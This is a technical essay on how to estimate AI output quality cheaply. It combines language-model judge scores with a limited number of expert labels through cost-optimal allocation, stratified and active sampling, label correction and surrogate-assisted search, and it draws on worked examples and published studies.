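Judging is cheap but not free, so a laboratory that has not yet scored its outputs must decide how many to score. If each judge score costs c_judge and each expert label costs c_expert, the total cost is N·c_judge + n·c_expert. At the cheapest combination, the last dollar spent on the judge reduces the variance as much as the last dollar spent on experts. One more judge score reduces it in proportion to R²/N², and one more expert label in proportion to (1 − R²)/n². Setting the reduction per dollar equal for both gives

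n/N = √[(1 − R²)c_judge / (R²c_expert)].

Suppose a judge score costs $0.05, an expert label costs $10 and R² is 0.5. The ratio of expert labels to judge scores is then about 7%, or one label for every 14 scores. To match the precision of 385 expert labels, the laboratory would buy about 207 labels and 2,915 judge scores for roughly $2,200, compared with $3,850 for expert labels alone. Having the judge score all 10,000 outputs would save ten more labels but raise the total to about $2,470.

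Because of the square root, the share of outputs that the laboratory should have experts label changes slowly with their price. If experts became a hundred times as expensive, that share would fall to a tenth of its previous size. When experts cost 200 times as much as the judge, using the judge saves money once R² exceeds about 0.02, leaving aside the cost of setting it up. The judge in the invented pool exceeds this threshold, but even the cheapest combination would save only about 5%.

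*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule but uses the judge's average squared error in place of (1 − R²) times the variance of the expert labels. The two rules give the same result when the judge's scores are already on the right scale. They give different results for the invented judge, whose average squared error is 0.102, compared with a variance of 0.020 in the expert labels. Under the 2025 rule, the laboratory should send everything to experts. Replacing each pass with a score of 0.14 and each rejection with 0.005 puts the verdicts on the right scale and recovers the small saving.

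In the documentation of glide, a software library for evaluating AI systems, *Cost estimates available* works through a simulated example at the same prices, with a $6,000 budget for estimating how often an assistant makes things up. Humans and the judge both label 150 conversations in a pilot, and the program then sends about 9% of further conversations to humans. The final estimate uses 575 human labels and 4,819 judge scores and has a margin of error of 2.0 percentage points. Spending the whole budget on humans would buy 600 labels and give a margin of about 2.4 points. The documentation equates the result with 1,374 human labels, but 800 to 900 would give the same 2.0-point margin, which is still a worthwhile gain for the same money.

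### Comparing two systems

Laboratories often want to know which of two models is better. This requires a separate correction for each model, and so a separate sample of expert labels for each. Mozer shows that if a laboratory pools the labels and applies one average correction to both models, the correction cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. Any difference in how the judge treats the two models then remains in full, and collecting more labels does not reduce this error.

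Arawjo gives an example with constructed data, in which a student tests whether new instructions improve the written feedback from an interview-practice tool. The judge gives longer feedback higher scores, and the new instructions make the feedback shorter, so the judge's scores show almost no difference between the versions (−0.08 on a 25-point scale). The student then labels 15 pieces of feedback from each version. The judge's scores agree well with these labels, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, which would usually be enough to trust the judge. But using the labels to correct the judge's scores separately for each version gives an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 2.32, close to the true improvement of 1.5 points built into the data.

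High agreement is a poor reason to skip the correction. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems, with ratings on a five-point scale. Uncorrected judge scores produced false findings most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a less noisy judge makes a consistent bias look statistically significant. The simulations deliberately included strongly biased judges, so they don't show how often this happens in practice, only that it can happen despite high agreement.

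### Learning R² from a pilot

All these calculations require R² before the main labelling begins, so the laboratory usually needs a pilot. Small pilots give imprecise estimates. If the true R² is 0.5 and the data are roughly normal, estimates from 95% of pilots with 50 labels would fall between 0.28 and 0.68. With 150 labels, the range narrows to between 0.38 and 0.61. The problem is worse for rare outputs, because more than a third of random pilots of 50 from the invented pool would contain no good outputs, making R² impossible to calculate.

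Overestimating R² leaves the laboratory with too few labels. If it estimates R² at 0.7 from a pilot, it will buy 119 labels for its five-point margin. If the true value is 0.5, those labels give the precision of about 235 labels used without the judge, instead of 385, and the margin is 6.4 points. If the true value is 0.2, they give the precision of 148, and the margin is 8 points. Underestimating R² only wastes money. A laboratory that planned for 0.5 when the true value was 0.7 would buy 197 labels when 119 would have been enough. Kim therefore suggests planning with a deliberately low value of R², or checking how the answer changes across a plausible range.

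The best ratio of expert labels to judge scores is much less sensitive to such mistakes. At the prices above, a laboratory that used the ratio for an R² of 0.7 when the true R² was 0.5 would pay about 1% more for the same precision. In the glide example, the pilot estimate of the rate of made-up answers was 14.7% when the true rate was 10%, but the program still sent 9.3% of conversations to humans, close to the 8.9% it would have sent with the true figures.

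If the pilot is a random sample from the same pool, its labels can count towards the final estimate, provided nobody has used them to improve the judge. Arawjo warns that even looking through the disagreements and adjusting the judge's instructions makes the labels unsuitable for the estimate. The judge then does better on those outputs than on the rest of the pool, so the measured gap between judge and experts is too small. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) describes the same problem in surveys whose prediction model learns from some of the cases later used to correct it. A laboratory that wants to improve its judge therefore needs a separate set of labels for that purpose.

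Overestimating R² does less damage than wrongly trusting an agreement statistic. The laboratory calculates its final margin from the gaps it observed, so with a reasonably large sample, a judge that performs worse than expected leaves the estimate unbiased but makes its confidence interval wide. The laboratory can then buy more labels or accept the wider margin.

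## Sending experts the outputs the judge is unsure about

A simple random sample gives every output the same chance of reaching an expert, so when good outputs are rare, most of the budget goes to outputs whose verdict is hardly in doubt. Of 500 labels drawn at random from the invented pool, about 443 would go to outputs the judge rejected, and typically only two of those outputs would be good. A laboratory can get a more precise estimate for the same money by still sampling at random but giving some outputs a higher chance of selection than others.

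### Dividing the labels between groups

One way to do this is to sort the pool into strata, groups of outputs with similar judge scores, and have experts label a random sample from each. The laboratory averages the expert labels within each stratum and then combines the averages according to size:

estimate = sum over all strata of (stratum's share of the pool × average expert label in the stratum).

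The calculation uses the judge's scores only to sort outputs into strata. It weights each stratum by its true size, so the estimate is unbiased however the laboratory divides the expert labels among the strata, as long as every stratum gets some.

In the invented pool, the natural strata are the shortlist, where 14% of outputs are good, and the rejects, where 0.45% are. Dividing 500 labels in proportion to size gives 57 to the shortlist and 443 to the rejects. A simple random sample would give the same split on average, but fixing the split avoids drawing too many or too few shortlisted outputs by chance. This cuts the variance by about 10%, which is also the judge's R². Stratifying by judge score uses the same information as correcting an estimate with judge scores.

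Neyman allocation, named after the statistician who described two-phase sampling, divides the labels in proportion to each stratum's size multiplied by the spread of its expert labels. If W is a stratum's share of the pool and S is the standard deviation of the expert labels within it, then

labels for the stratum = n × W·S / (sum of W·S over all strata).

For pass-or-fail labels, S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of good outputs in the stratum. Adding one label to a stratum reduces the variance of the estimate by an amount proportional to (W·S/labels)². The laboratory can therefore reduce the variance by moving labels from strata where this quantity is small to strata where it is large, until it is equal across strata.

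The spread is about 0.35 in the shortlist and 0.07 in the rejects, so an output on the shortlist should be about five times as likely to be sent to an expert. The rejects still get most of the expert labels because there are nearly eight times as many of them.

| Way of dividing 500 labels | Shortlist | Rejects | Variance | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 57 | about 443 | 100% | 1.23 points |
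| In proportion to size | 57 | 443 | 90% | 1.17 points |
| Neyman allocation | 200 | 300 | 50% | 0.87 points |

Without the judge, a laboratory needs about 750 expert labels to estimate the base rate to within one percentage point. If it uses the judge only to correct a random sample, it needs about 690. If it also uses the judge to choose which outputs experts check, with Neyman allocation, it needs about 380, roughly half as many as without the judge.

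This gain depends on how much the spread differs between strata. If half the pool were good, the spread with the same judge would be 0.31 in the shortlist and 0.39 in the rejects. Sampling in proportion to size would then cut the variance by 49.5%, and Neyman allocation by 50%. So unequal sampling helps most when good outputs are rare and the judge puts most of them in a small shortlist.

Kim works through a case with 500 outputs of each of two types. The judge's R² is 0.8 on the first type and 0.3 on the second, and the goal is to match the precision of 200 expert labels used without a judge. The number of labels each type needs depends on the spread of the part the judge doesn't predict, and this spread is proportional to √(1 − R²). The split that needs the fewest expert labels uses 33 of the first type and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. A poor split, with 150 of the first type and 45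 of the second, needs 195 for the same precision.

The comparison with the 195-label design exaggerates the benefit, because that design puts most of its labels where the judge is most reliable. Taking equal numbers of both types would require about 101 labels by Kim's formula, only seven more than the best design. Across the other cases Kim considers, stratifying needs at most 12.9% fewer labels than sampling at a uniform rate. That maximum requires a large gap in R², with 0.8 for one type and 0.1 for the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction is barely 2%.

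### An audit probability for every output

A laboratory can also do without groups and give each output its own audit probability. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extend the basic correction for random samples in this way. If π is an output's audit probability, their estimate is

estimate = average over the pool of [judge score + checked × (expert label − judge score)/π],

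where "checked" is 1 if an expert labelled the output and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π makes up for the unequal chances. An output with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times when an expert does check it, so over many repetitions every output's error counts once. If all outputs have the same π, the formula reduces to the basic correction.

Leaving out these weights can badly distort the result. Suppose experts label 200 outputs from the shortlist and 300 from the rejects, as Neyman allocation recommends. They will find about 29 good outputs on average, almost all of them from the shortlist. Dividing 29 by 500 would give a base rate of 5.8%, nearly three times the true 2%, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not help. With the weights, each label from the shortlist stands for 5.7 outputs and each label from the rejects for 29.5. The estimates for the two groups then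 average 160 and 40 good outputs, which match the true counts.

The variance of the estimate is

variance = (1/N) × {variance of the expert labels + average of [(expert label − judge score)² × (1/π − 1)]}.

For a fixed budget, this is smallest when π is proportional to the expected size of the judge's error on that output (strictly, the square root of the expected squared error). Nobody knows the expected error in advance, so it has to be estimated. For numerical ratings, Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past data to predict how far off the first will be. For yes-or-no labels, they use 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to "yes". This equals 1 when the model is undecided and 0.02 when it is 99% confident.

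That measure favors uncertain outputs more strongly than is optimal under their theory. If a model reports its most likely verdict and its probabilities are accurate, the best probability of sending an output to an expert is proportional to the square root of the model's chance of being wrong. An output on which the model is 99% confident should then be 14% as likely to reach an expert as one on which it is 50% confident. Under the practical measure, it is only 2% as likely.

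As with random sampling, the judge's scores must be on the right scale. In the invented pool, the best audit probabilities for rescaled scores are the same as under Neyman allocation. If the raw scores of 1 and 0 are used instead, the estimate has about 18% more variance than one from 500 random labels without the judge, even with the best audit probabilities.

A more serious danger comes from outputs on which the judge is confident but wrong. Suppose such an output has an audit probability of 0.1% and an expert happens to check it. The error then counts 1,000 times and moves the estimate for a pool of 10,000 by ten percentage points. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling:

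mixed audit probability = (1 − τ) × π + τ × n/N.

With τ at 0.5 and 500 labels for 10,000 outputs, every output has at least a 2.5% chance of being audited, and a single error can move the estimate by at most 0.4 points. This protection sacrifices little precision. In the invented pool, mixing Neyman allocation half and half with uniform sampling sends about 26% of the labels to the shortlist instead of 40%, and still cuts the variance by about 45%.

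Zrnic and Candès tested the method on three real datasets. The one most like estimating a pass rate was a survey about the 2020 US presidential election, used to estimate the share of people who approved of each candidate's messaging. For Joe Biden, the method needed over 85% fewer responses than random sampling without a model, but only about 25% fewer than random sampling that used the same model's predictions. Most of the reduction came from the predictions, and choosing whom to ask added a smaller but useful amount. Choosing mattered more in census data on age and income, where it reduced the number of responses needed by over 60%, although the target there was a regression coefficient rather than a rate.

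### Whether confidence shows where the judge errs

All these gains depend on knowing where expert labels vary, and the judge's confidence may be a misleading guide to this. Suppose the judge's probabilities imply that one reject in 10,000 is good, when the true figure is about 45. Neyman allocation based on these probabilities would put 82% of the expert labels on the shortlist, making the variance 8% higher than with a simple random sample and 20% higher than with sampling in proportion to size. If the probabilities implied one in 1,000, a smaller error, the allocation would still cut the variance by 43%. Mixing in uniform sampling would turn the 8% increase from the more overconfident judge into a 49% cut.

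Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on four real datasets in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. Three record which of two model responses people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 comparisons), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Language models from Mistral and from Alibaba's Qwen team were the judges for these. The fourth, AttributedQA, contains answers from 19 systems to the same 1,000 questions, and people marked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. The judge for that dataset was an older automatic scorer.

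People had already labelled everything in these datasets, so Liu and colleagues could hide the labels, reveal only those that a method selected, and compare its estimate with the true average. In the main experiments, they let each method use a quarter of the labels. They measured the mean squared error, which equals the variance for an unbiased estimate.

As a baseline, they divided each pool into ten groups by judge score, sampled from each group in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels. If a dataset already had categories, such as types of task, they made ten score groups within each category. The baseline alone worked well. On the preference data, sampling without the score groups gave errors 7% to 62% higher, and for one AttributedQA system the error was almost three times as high.

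Correcting the estimate with the judge's scores then helped very little. The best possible linear correction, which Liu and colleagues could calculate only because they had all the labels, reduced the error by a further 1.00% to 5.27%. Corrections fitted to the sampled labels alone often did not reduce the error at all. Without score groups, similar corrections had reduced the error on the preference data by 5% to 38%. A laboratory that already samples by judge score can therefore skip the correction with little loss of accuracy, and it then does not need to estimate a weight.

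Unequal allocation had much larger effects in both directions. Liu and colleagues used the judge's probabilities to predict the spread of human labels in each group, then used Neyman's formula to set each group's sample size. Compared with proportional sampling, this lowered the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. On the preference data, with newer judges, it ranged from a 7% reduction to a 4% increase.

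The two extreme cases show why the results varied so much. For the system with the largest gain, human labels did not vary in the five lowest-scoring groups, so moving labels away from them did no harm, as with the rejects in the invented pool. For the system with the largest loss, the scores in the top group were almost all close to 1, so the method cut the group's share from 25 labels to five. People had accepted only 77% of the answers in that group, and the cut made its contribution to the variance about six times as large.

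Liu and colleagues also changed the judge's confidence artificially. The error rose in 26 of 27 cases when they sharpened it, so that a probability of 80% became 94%, and fell in 20 of 27 when they softened it, so that 80% became 67%. Softening usually moved the allocation closer to proportional sampling. In one case it reduced the error even though the average scores then matched the human labels less well, so its main benefit may be preventing extreme allocations.

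Even perfect knowledge of the spread would not always have helped much. In HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, the best possible allocation would have cut the error by 11.1%, while allocation based on the judge's probabilities cut it by 7.1%. When only 5% of the pool was labeled, using the judge's probabilities cut the error by 2.6%. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling from five to ten score groups, or from fewer groups when the budget is small.

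This advice is sensible for a laboratory that knows nothing about its judge's errors. It may be too cautious when good outputs are rare, because the preference data had no group like the invented pool's rejects, which contain almost no good outputs. If past expert labels show that nearly all rejects are bad, a laboratory could reasonably give the shortlist two or three times its proportional share of labels. In the invented pool, using a quarter of the labels on the shortlist would cut the variance by 44%.

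### Pilots and mixed sampling rules

If the judge's confidence is unreliable, a laboratory can use a pilot to measure the spread of expert labels within each score group directly. For AttributedQA, Liu and colleagues used 50 of their 250 labels for a pilot, or about five per score group. Five yes-or-no labels give little information about spread. If 10% of a group's outputs are good, all five labels will be the same about 59% of the time, and the measured spread will be zero.

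For all 19 systems, allocating expert checks based on the pilot alone gave larger errors than allocating them based on the judge's confidence. Averaging the two allocations reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, typically by about 7%, compared with using confidence alone. On the preference data, however, averaging helped in only one of eight cases.

The averaged allocation also made the estimates look more certain than they were. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the system. Allocations based on the judge's confidence alone achieved 94% to 95%. The pilot labels affect how many more labels a group receives, and therefore how much the pilot labels count in the final average. If the pilot happens to show no variation in a group, that group gets few further labels, and the misleading pilot results keep most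 of their influence.

Liu and colleagues also tried two ways of combining the labels that avoid this bias. One beat proportional sampling for only one system, and the other for none, when allocations were based on the pilot alone. Removing the bias also did not fully fix the intervals. The formula for their width was correct on average, but it usually gave too small a value and occasionally a very large one. The same can happen without a pilot. When experts check 300 rejects from the invented pool, about a quarter of samples will contain no good output, and the usual formula will then treat the number of good rejects as known to be zero.

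Choosing individual outputs did not solve these problems. A version of Zrnic and Candès's method with a strict limit on labels beat proportional sampling from score groups for seven of the 19 systems. Robust ASI, a newer variant that compromises between active and uniform sampling, beat a uniform version of itself for 18 systems but beat proportional sampling from score groups for only four. It also exceeded its label budget in about 48% of runs, because it controls only the expected number of labels. Many papers compare active sampling with uniform sampling, which may overstate its benefit to a laboratory that already stratifies.

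*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) also casts doubt on how much the uncertainty measure contributes. Sfyraki and Wang reran Zrnic and Candès's code on the same election survey, using the version that updates its model as responses arrive. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the half-and-half mixture. They found a similar pattern on two other real datasets and a simulated one.

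This changes how to read some of the original results. Zrnic and Candès started with a model trained on only ten survey responses. Choosing people by such a poor model's uncertainty could be worse than choosing them at random. Once they updated the model after every 100 responses, the method needed about 30% to 35% fewer responses than uniform sampling. But the uniform method kept the original poor model, so much of the saving may have come from better predictions rather than a better choice of people. The 25% saving from the main experiment doesn't have this problem, because both methods there used the same model.

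Sfyraki and Wang also prove an error bound that holds at every step, which is useful to a laboratory that watches its results as they come in. They also show that a certain learning rule ends up using the highest audit probability the budget allows. That rule sets the probability before the output is seen, so the analysis does not show whether choosing outputs by their uncertainty can work.

A laboratory with several judges has to decide which to consult as well as which outputs to send to experts. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covers both decisions with a single budget. The method consults a more expensive judge only where it should reduce the remaining error enough to justify its price, then sets audit probabilities in proportion to the error that remains. Brawand and colleagues report that this can narrow the intervals, though how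 much depends on prices, budgets and the judges' errors. Their proof that the intervals are valid requires every audit probability to stay above some minimum. The method also needs a fully labelled set of outputs to start with, which the budget doesn't include. For a laboratory with only a few hundred expert labels in total, labelling that set could use up the saving.

Estimating most systems more precisely does not always lead to better decisions. When Liu and colleagues used 250 labels per system to pick the best of the 19, proportional sampling chose correctly 99.1% of the time. Sampling based on the judge's confidence chose correctly 97.2% of the time, even though it gave more precise estimates for 13 of the systems. With 100 labels per system, the two methods chose correctly 89.9% and 85.8% of the time. Picking the best system depends mostly on how precisely the top few are estimated,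 and confidence-based sampling was less precise for those.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) looked at another kind of decision, whether a researcher would correctly conclude that two groups of texts differ. It considered three ways of choosing texts for people to label: sampling at random, taking the texts on which the model expressed the least confidence, and sampling in proportion to the model's predicted errors, with 10% uniform sampling mixed in. Combining these with different ways of using the labels and choosing a model gave 21 approaches, which were tested on 2,361 hypotheses.

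Taking only the texts the model is least confident about is risky for this purpose, because the other texts have no chance of selection and no weighting can make up for that. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, analyses that used only 100 human labels found a difference that wasn't there about 10% of the time. Adding uncorrected model labels for all the remaining texts raised that rate to 30% to 40%. Corrections brought false findings down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. The tests used GPT-4o and older or smaller models. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but the trade-off would remain, because a correction that properly accounts for the model's errors makes the intervals wider.

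### Correcting every wrong label

Some laboratories want to fix the judge's mistakes, for example because they will train another model on the labels. Random sampling is wasteful for this purpose, and experts should start with the outputs whose labels are most likely to be wrong. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one language model labels every item, a second estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people review the items with the highest probabilities until the budget runs out.

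If the second model could identify every error, people would need to check only the wrong labels, so the ideal budget is the first model's error rate. GPT-4o correctly labeled 88.5% of the photographs in one dataset, so Lin and colleagues set the budget there at 11.5%. Across six datasets of images and texts, the ideal budget ranged from 10% to 34%. For five of the six, models trained on the partly corrected labels came within two percentage points of the accuracy of models trained entirely on human labels.

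Some errors remained because the second model missed them. Label quality rose quickly while people corrected the obvious mistakes, then levelled off. On most datasets, the labels became perfect only when people had reviewed everything. Lin and colleagues recommend adding a buffer to the ideal budget. A 10% buffer almost eliminated the remaining loss in accuracy on four of the six datasets and reduced it considerably on the other two.

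The best way to choose items for correction differs from the best way to choose them for an estimate. Lin and colleagues found that sampling items in proportion to their estimated chance of error, with the usual weights, could ruin the training, because items with tiny audit probabilities received very large weights that made it unstable. On a dataset of car photographs, the trained model was 76 percentage points less accurate than one trained on human labels. Reviewing every item whose estimated chance of error was above a fixed cut-off reduced the gap to 1.9 points. But items below the cut-off are never audited, so the laboratory learns nothing about the errors among them.

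In the invented pool, the judge is wrong about 1,020 outputs, so the ideal budget is 1,020 checks. Using the judge's verdicts alone to choose what experts check comes close to this, because 86% of the outputs on the shortlist are bad. If experts read the whole shortlist, 1,140 checks correct 980 errors and raise the share of correct verdicts from 89.8% to 99.6%. The other 40 errors are good outputs that the judge rejected, so the corrected labels would still miss a fifth of the good outputs and put the base rate at 1.6% instead of 2%.

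To set such a budget, the laboratory also needs to know the judge's error rate, which it can learn only from a random sample. A sample of 140 labels gives the error rate to within about five percentage points, which would leave the ideal budget anywhere from about 520 to 1,520 checks.

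## Spending the checks on the judge's top-ranked outputs

A laboratory that wants only one correct proof or one good design does not need to know its judge's error rate. Its experts can start with the highest-scoring output and work down the ranking until they find something good enough or the budget runs out. Engineers have worked this way for decades because testing a design can take a lot of computing time. *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) mentions airflow simulations that take more than ten hours each on a high-performance computer.

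### Screening many designs and testing a few

Many of these engineers use evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm starts with a set of designs, makes altered copies of the best ones, tests the copies and repeats. Pre-selection adds a surrogate, a model that predicts the test results and takes less effort to run than the test. The surrogate plays the role of the judge. In each round the algorithm creates more designs than the engineers can test, the surrogate scores them all, and only the top-scoring ones get a real test. The designs with the best test results become the parents of the next round, and the algorithm updates the surrogate with the new results.

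Preen and Bull (2014), in *Design Mining Interacting Wind Turbines*, tried this on physical objects. They wanted two small turbines that would spin fast side by side in front of a fan, and each turbine took about half an hour to 3D-print. A neural network scored 1,000 candidate designs at a time, and they printed only the best. After 160 turbines, the fastest pair reached a combined 2,692 revolutions per minute, compared with 2,429 for an earlier surrogate method and 2,209 without a surrogate. The network was trained on the first 120 turbines, so the whole gain came from the last 40.

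Under pre-selection, a design can become a parent only after a real test. *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks* (Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff, 2005) compared pre-selection with three methods that also let untested designs become parents if the surrogate predicted good results. Each method had 1,200 real evaluations on each of three standard test problems. Pre-selection was the most stable. On one problem it beat an algorithm without a surrogate in almost all of 20 runs, while the other methods' results varied widely. When untested designs can become parents, the search may settle on a false optimum, a design that scores best only because the surrogate is wrong about it. Jin considers this very likely when the surrogate replaces real tests altogether.

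*Evolution Strategies with Controlled Model Assistance* (Ulmer, Streichert and Zell, 2004) adjusts how many designs the surrogate screens for each one tested, based on the surrogate's recent accuracy. The algorithm tests 35 designs per round and keeps the best five as parents. It then checks which five of the 35 the surrogate would have picked and awards points for each correct pick, from 34 for the best design and 33 for the second best down to 30 for the fifth. A perfect surrogate earns 160 points, and picking at random earns about 23 on average. The algorithm screens more designs in the next round if the surrogate beats the random average and fewer if it does worse.

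To test this, Ulmer and colleagues added noise to the real evaluations in blocks of 1,000. The number of screened designs fell when the noise began and recovered when it stopped. The search also found better designs than one that always screened 70. The printed formula probably contains a misprint, because it shrinks the increase to zero as the surrogate approaches perfection, while the accompanying text describes the opposite.

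### How accurate the surrogate has to be

Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, measured how much a surrogate's accuracy matters. They defined accuracy as the chance of correctly choosing the better of two designs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They simulated a surrogate at each accuracy level by randomly reversing the true answer at the corresponding rate. They compared three ways of combining real and surrogate evaluations on six test problems, with 2,000 real evaluations per run and 21 runs for each setting.

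| Method | Which designs get a real evaluation | Accuracy at which Hanawa and colleagues recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual-based | The 20 top-ranked designs in each round; the others keep their surrogate ranking | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Generation-based | One design after every 30 rounds guided by the surrogate | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| Pre-selection | Every new design that the surrogate predicts will beat its parent | 1.00 |

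Pre-selection gave the best results only with a perfect surrogate, but a bad surrogate did it little harm. With a surrogate that guessed at random, it did about as well as a search with no surrogate, and its results improved steadily as the surrogate became more accurate. With the same random guessing, the generation-based method did worse than a search with no surrogate on five of the six problems in their harder, 30-variable versions.

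The simulation probably overstates how well the generation-based method works. The simulated surrogate makes a fresh random error at each comparison, so many of its errors cancel out over 30 rounds. A real judge tends to repeat its mistakes, and a long search without expert checks can end up favoring outputs that exploit them. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that a real surrogate is more accurate in some regions of the design space than in others because of the designs it was trained on. The generation-based method also needs a system that can keep producing new outputs from old ones, so it isn't an option for a laboratory that can only choose which outputs to check from a fixed pool.

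### What 20 checks can find

In the invented pool, finding a good output takes about seven checks on average from the shortlist, compared with 50 in an unscreened search. Twenty checks from the shortlist have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. For the shortlist, the average number of checks per good output is 1 divided by its precision. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use this average to measure how much expert time a judge requires.

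Starting at the top of the ranking makes sense because precision is usually higher there. Suppose the judge gives graded scores, and a stricter cut-off passes only 30% of the good outputs but just 1% of the bad ones. The shortlist then leaves out 140 of the 200 good outputs, but experts need only about 2.6 checks per good output found. This cut-off works very well for a laboratory that needs only one good output, but poorly if it wants all 200.

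Experts can also stop as soon as they find a good output. With a limit of 20 checks, they will use fewer than seven on average. A laboratory with 200 checks could therefore cover about 29 problems with pools like this one, rather than the ten it would cover at a fixed 20 checks each. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, simulated a similar policy on programming problems, stopping at the first program that passed a set of public tests. This used 5% to 25% less computation with about the same success rate. Using the saved computation on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. The gain was small mainly because the models could not solve most of the problems at all.

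Often quality is a matter of degree. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate designs whose true quality follows a normal distribution, and the correlation between the judge's scores and quality is 0.7. Such a judge picks the better of two random candidates about 75% of the time. If we measure both scores and quality in standard deviations from their averages, then

quality = 0.7 × judge's score + 0.71 × random noise.

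The highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.24 on average, so the expected quality of the judge's top pick is 0.7 × 3.24, or about 2.3. The top 20 candidates have an average score of 2.4 and an average quality of 1.7. The best of them is typically 1.4 above that average quality, so an expert who checks all 20 can expect to find a candidate with a quality of about 3.1. Checking 20 at random would find a best candidate of about 1.9, and checking all 1,000 would find one of about 3.2.

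| Correlation between judge and quality | Trusting the judge's top pick | Checking the judge's top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

These figures strongly support spending expert checks on the judge's top-ranked outputs. Matching the result of checking the judge's top 20 would take around 600 random checks. The same judge, with an R² of 0.49, would only halve the number of labels needed to estimate average quality. Even a weak judge with a correlation of 0.3 is worth having if experts check its top 20, although trusting its top pick without checks would be worse than checking 20 candidates at random. The first few checks matter most. With a correlation of 0.7, checking just the top five raises the expected quality from 2.3 to about 2.9.

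*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) provides a real example of trusting the top pick, from a search that produced 60 versions of a harness, the software that controls how a language model works on a task. The search used partial scores, based on about 20% of a full evaluation, and a full evaluation of all 60 versions followed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.62. The version with the highest partial score came 12th in the full evaluation, solving 51.3% of the tasks, while the best version solved 54.7%. When the partial scores used only 7% of a full evaluation, the correlation fell to 0.13, yet the top pick came 10th. The ranks in a single search therefore depend heavily on luck.

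Proving that a candidate is the best takes far more checks than finding a very good one. *Top-k on a Budget* (Oettershagen, 2026) studies this problem for a cheap, noisy evaluator and a scarce, exact one, such as a human expert. The cheap evaluator gives each candidate a range that should contain its true quality. Experts then need to check only the candidates whose ranges include the cut-off for the top group. The number of checks depends on how many candidates lie close to the cut-off, and Oettershagen proves that no method can avoid this dependence in the worst case.

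In the example with 1,000 candidates, each range would have to extend about 2.9 standard deviations either side of the prediction for all of them to be correct at once 95% of the time. All 1,000 ranges would then overlap. An expert working down the ranking could stop once no unchecked candidate's range extended above the quality of the best candidate found, but this would still take about 300 checks. In Oettershagen's setting, repeating the cheap evaluation narrows the ranges because its errors average out. This doesn't work with a judge that makes the same error every time.

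### False passes when good outputs are rare

The case for checking the top of the ranking weakens when good outputs are very rare. If only 0.2% of the invented pool were good, finding each good output with the same judge would take about 63 checks, and 20 checks would have only a 27% chance of finding one. False passes outnumber good outputs on this judge's shortlist whenever fewer than one output in nine is good. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of automated discovery, describes the same problem in systems that keep whatever passes their verifier. As new discoveries become rarer, a constant false-positive rate lets invalid results accumulate faster than real ones.

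Researchers first studied this problem closely in systems with no expert at the end. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that imperfect tests limit what a weak model can gain by writing programs until one passes, a method many then hoped would let weak models match strong ones. They let models try until a program passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked that program with a much more thorough set. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. The models solved the easy problems early, and a program that finally passed on a hard problem was more likely to be wrong.

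Their models are out of date, but Iyengar gives an exact formula for the ceiling that applies to any model. If a system generates N candidates for one problem and submits a random one of those that pass, then

chance of success = precision × [1 − (1 − q)^N],

where q is the chance that a candidate passes. With the invented judge, 20 candidates give a 91% chance that something passes but only a 13% chance of submitting a good output. Generating more candidates can never raise this above the judge's precision of 14%. An expert who checks each pass removes the ceiling, because a false pass then wastes a check and does not become a wrong answer. The cost of an imperfect judge is therefore the expert's time.

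Human checks confirm that an automatic verifier's passes are less reliable on hard problems. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier accepted an answer. Experts then reviewed a random sample of the accepted answers. They rejected 28% where the model had needed two attempts, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. Two language models given the same job caught far fewer false passes, rejecting only 24% and 13% of the answers that had taken five to eight attempts. A laboratory that uses a second AI judge to estimate its share of false passes may therefore badly underestimate how many expert checks it needs.

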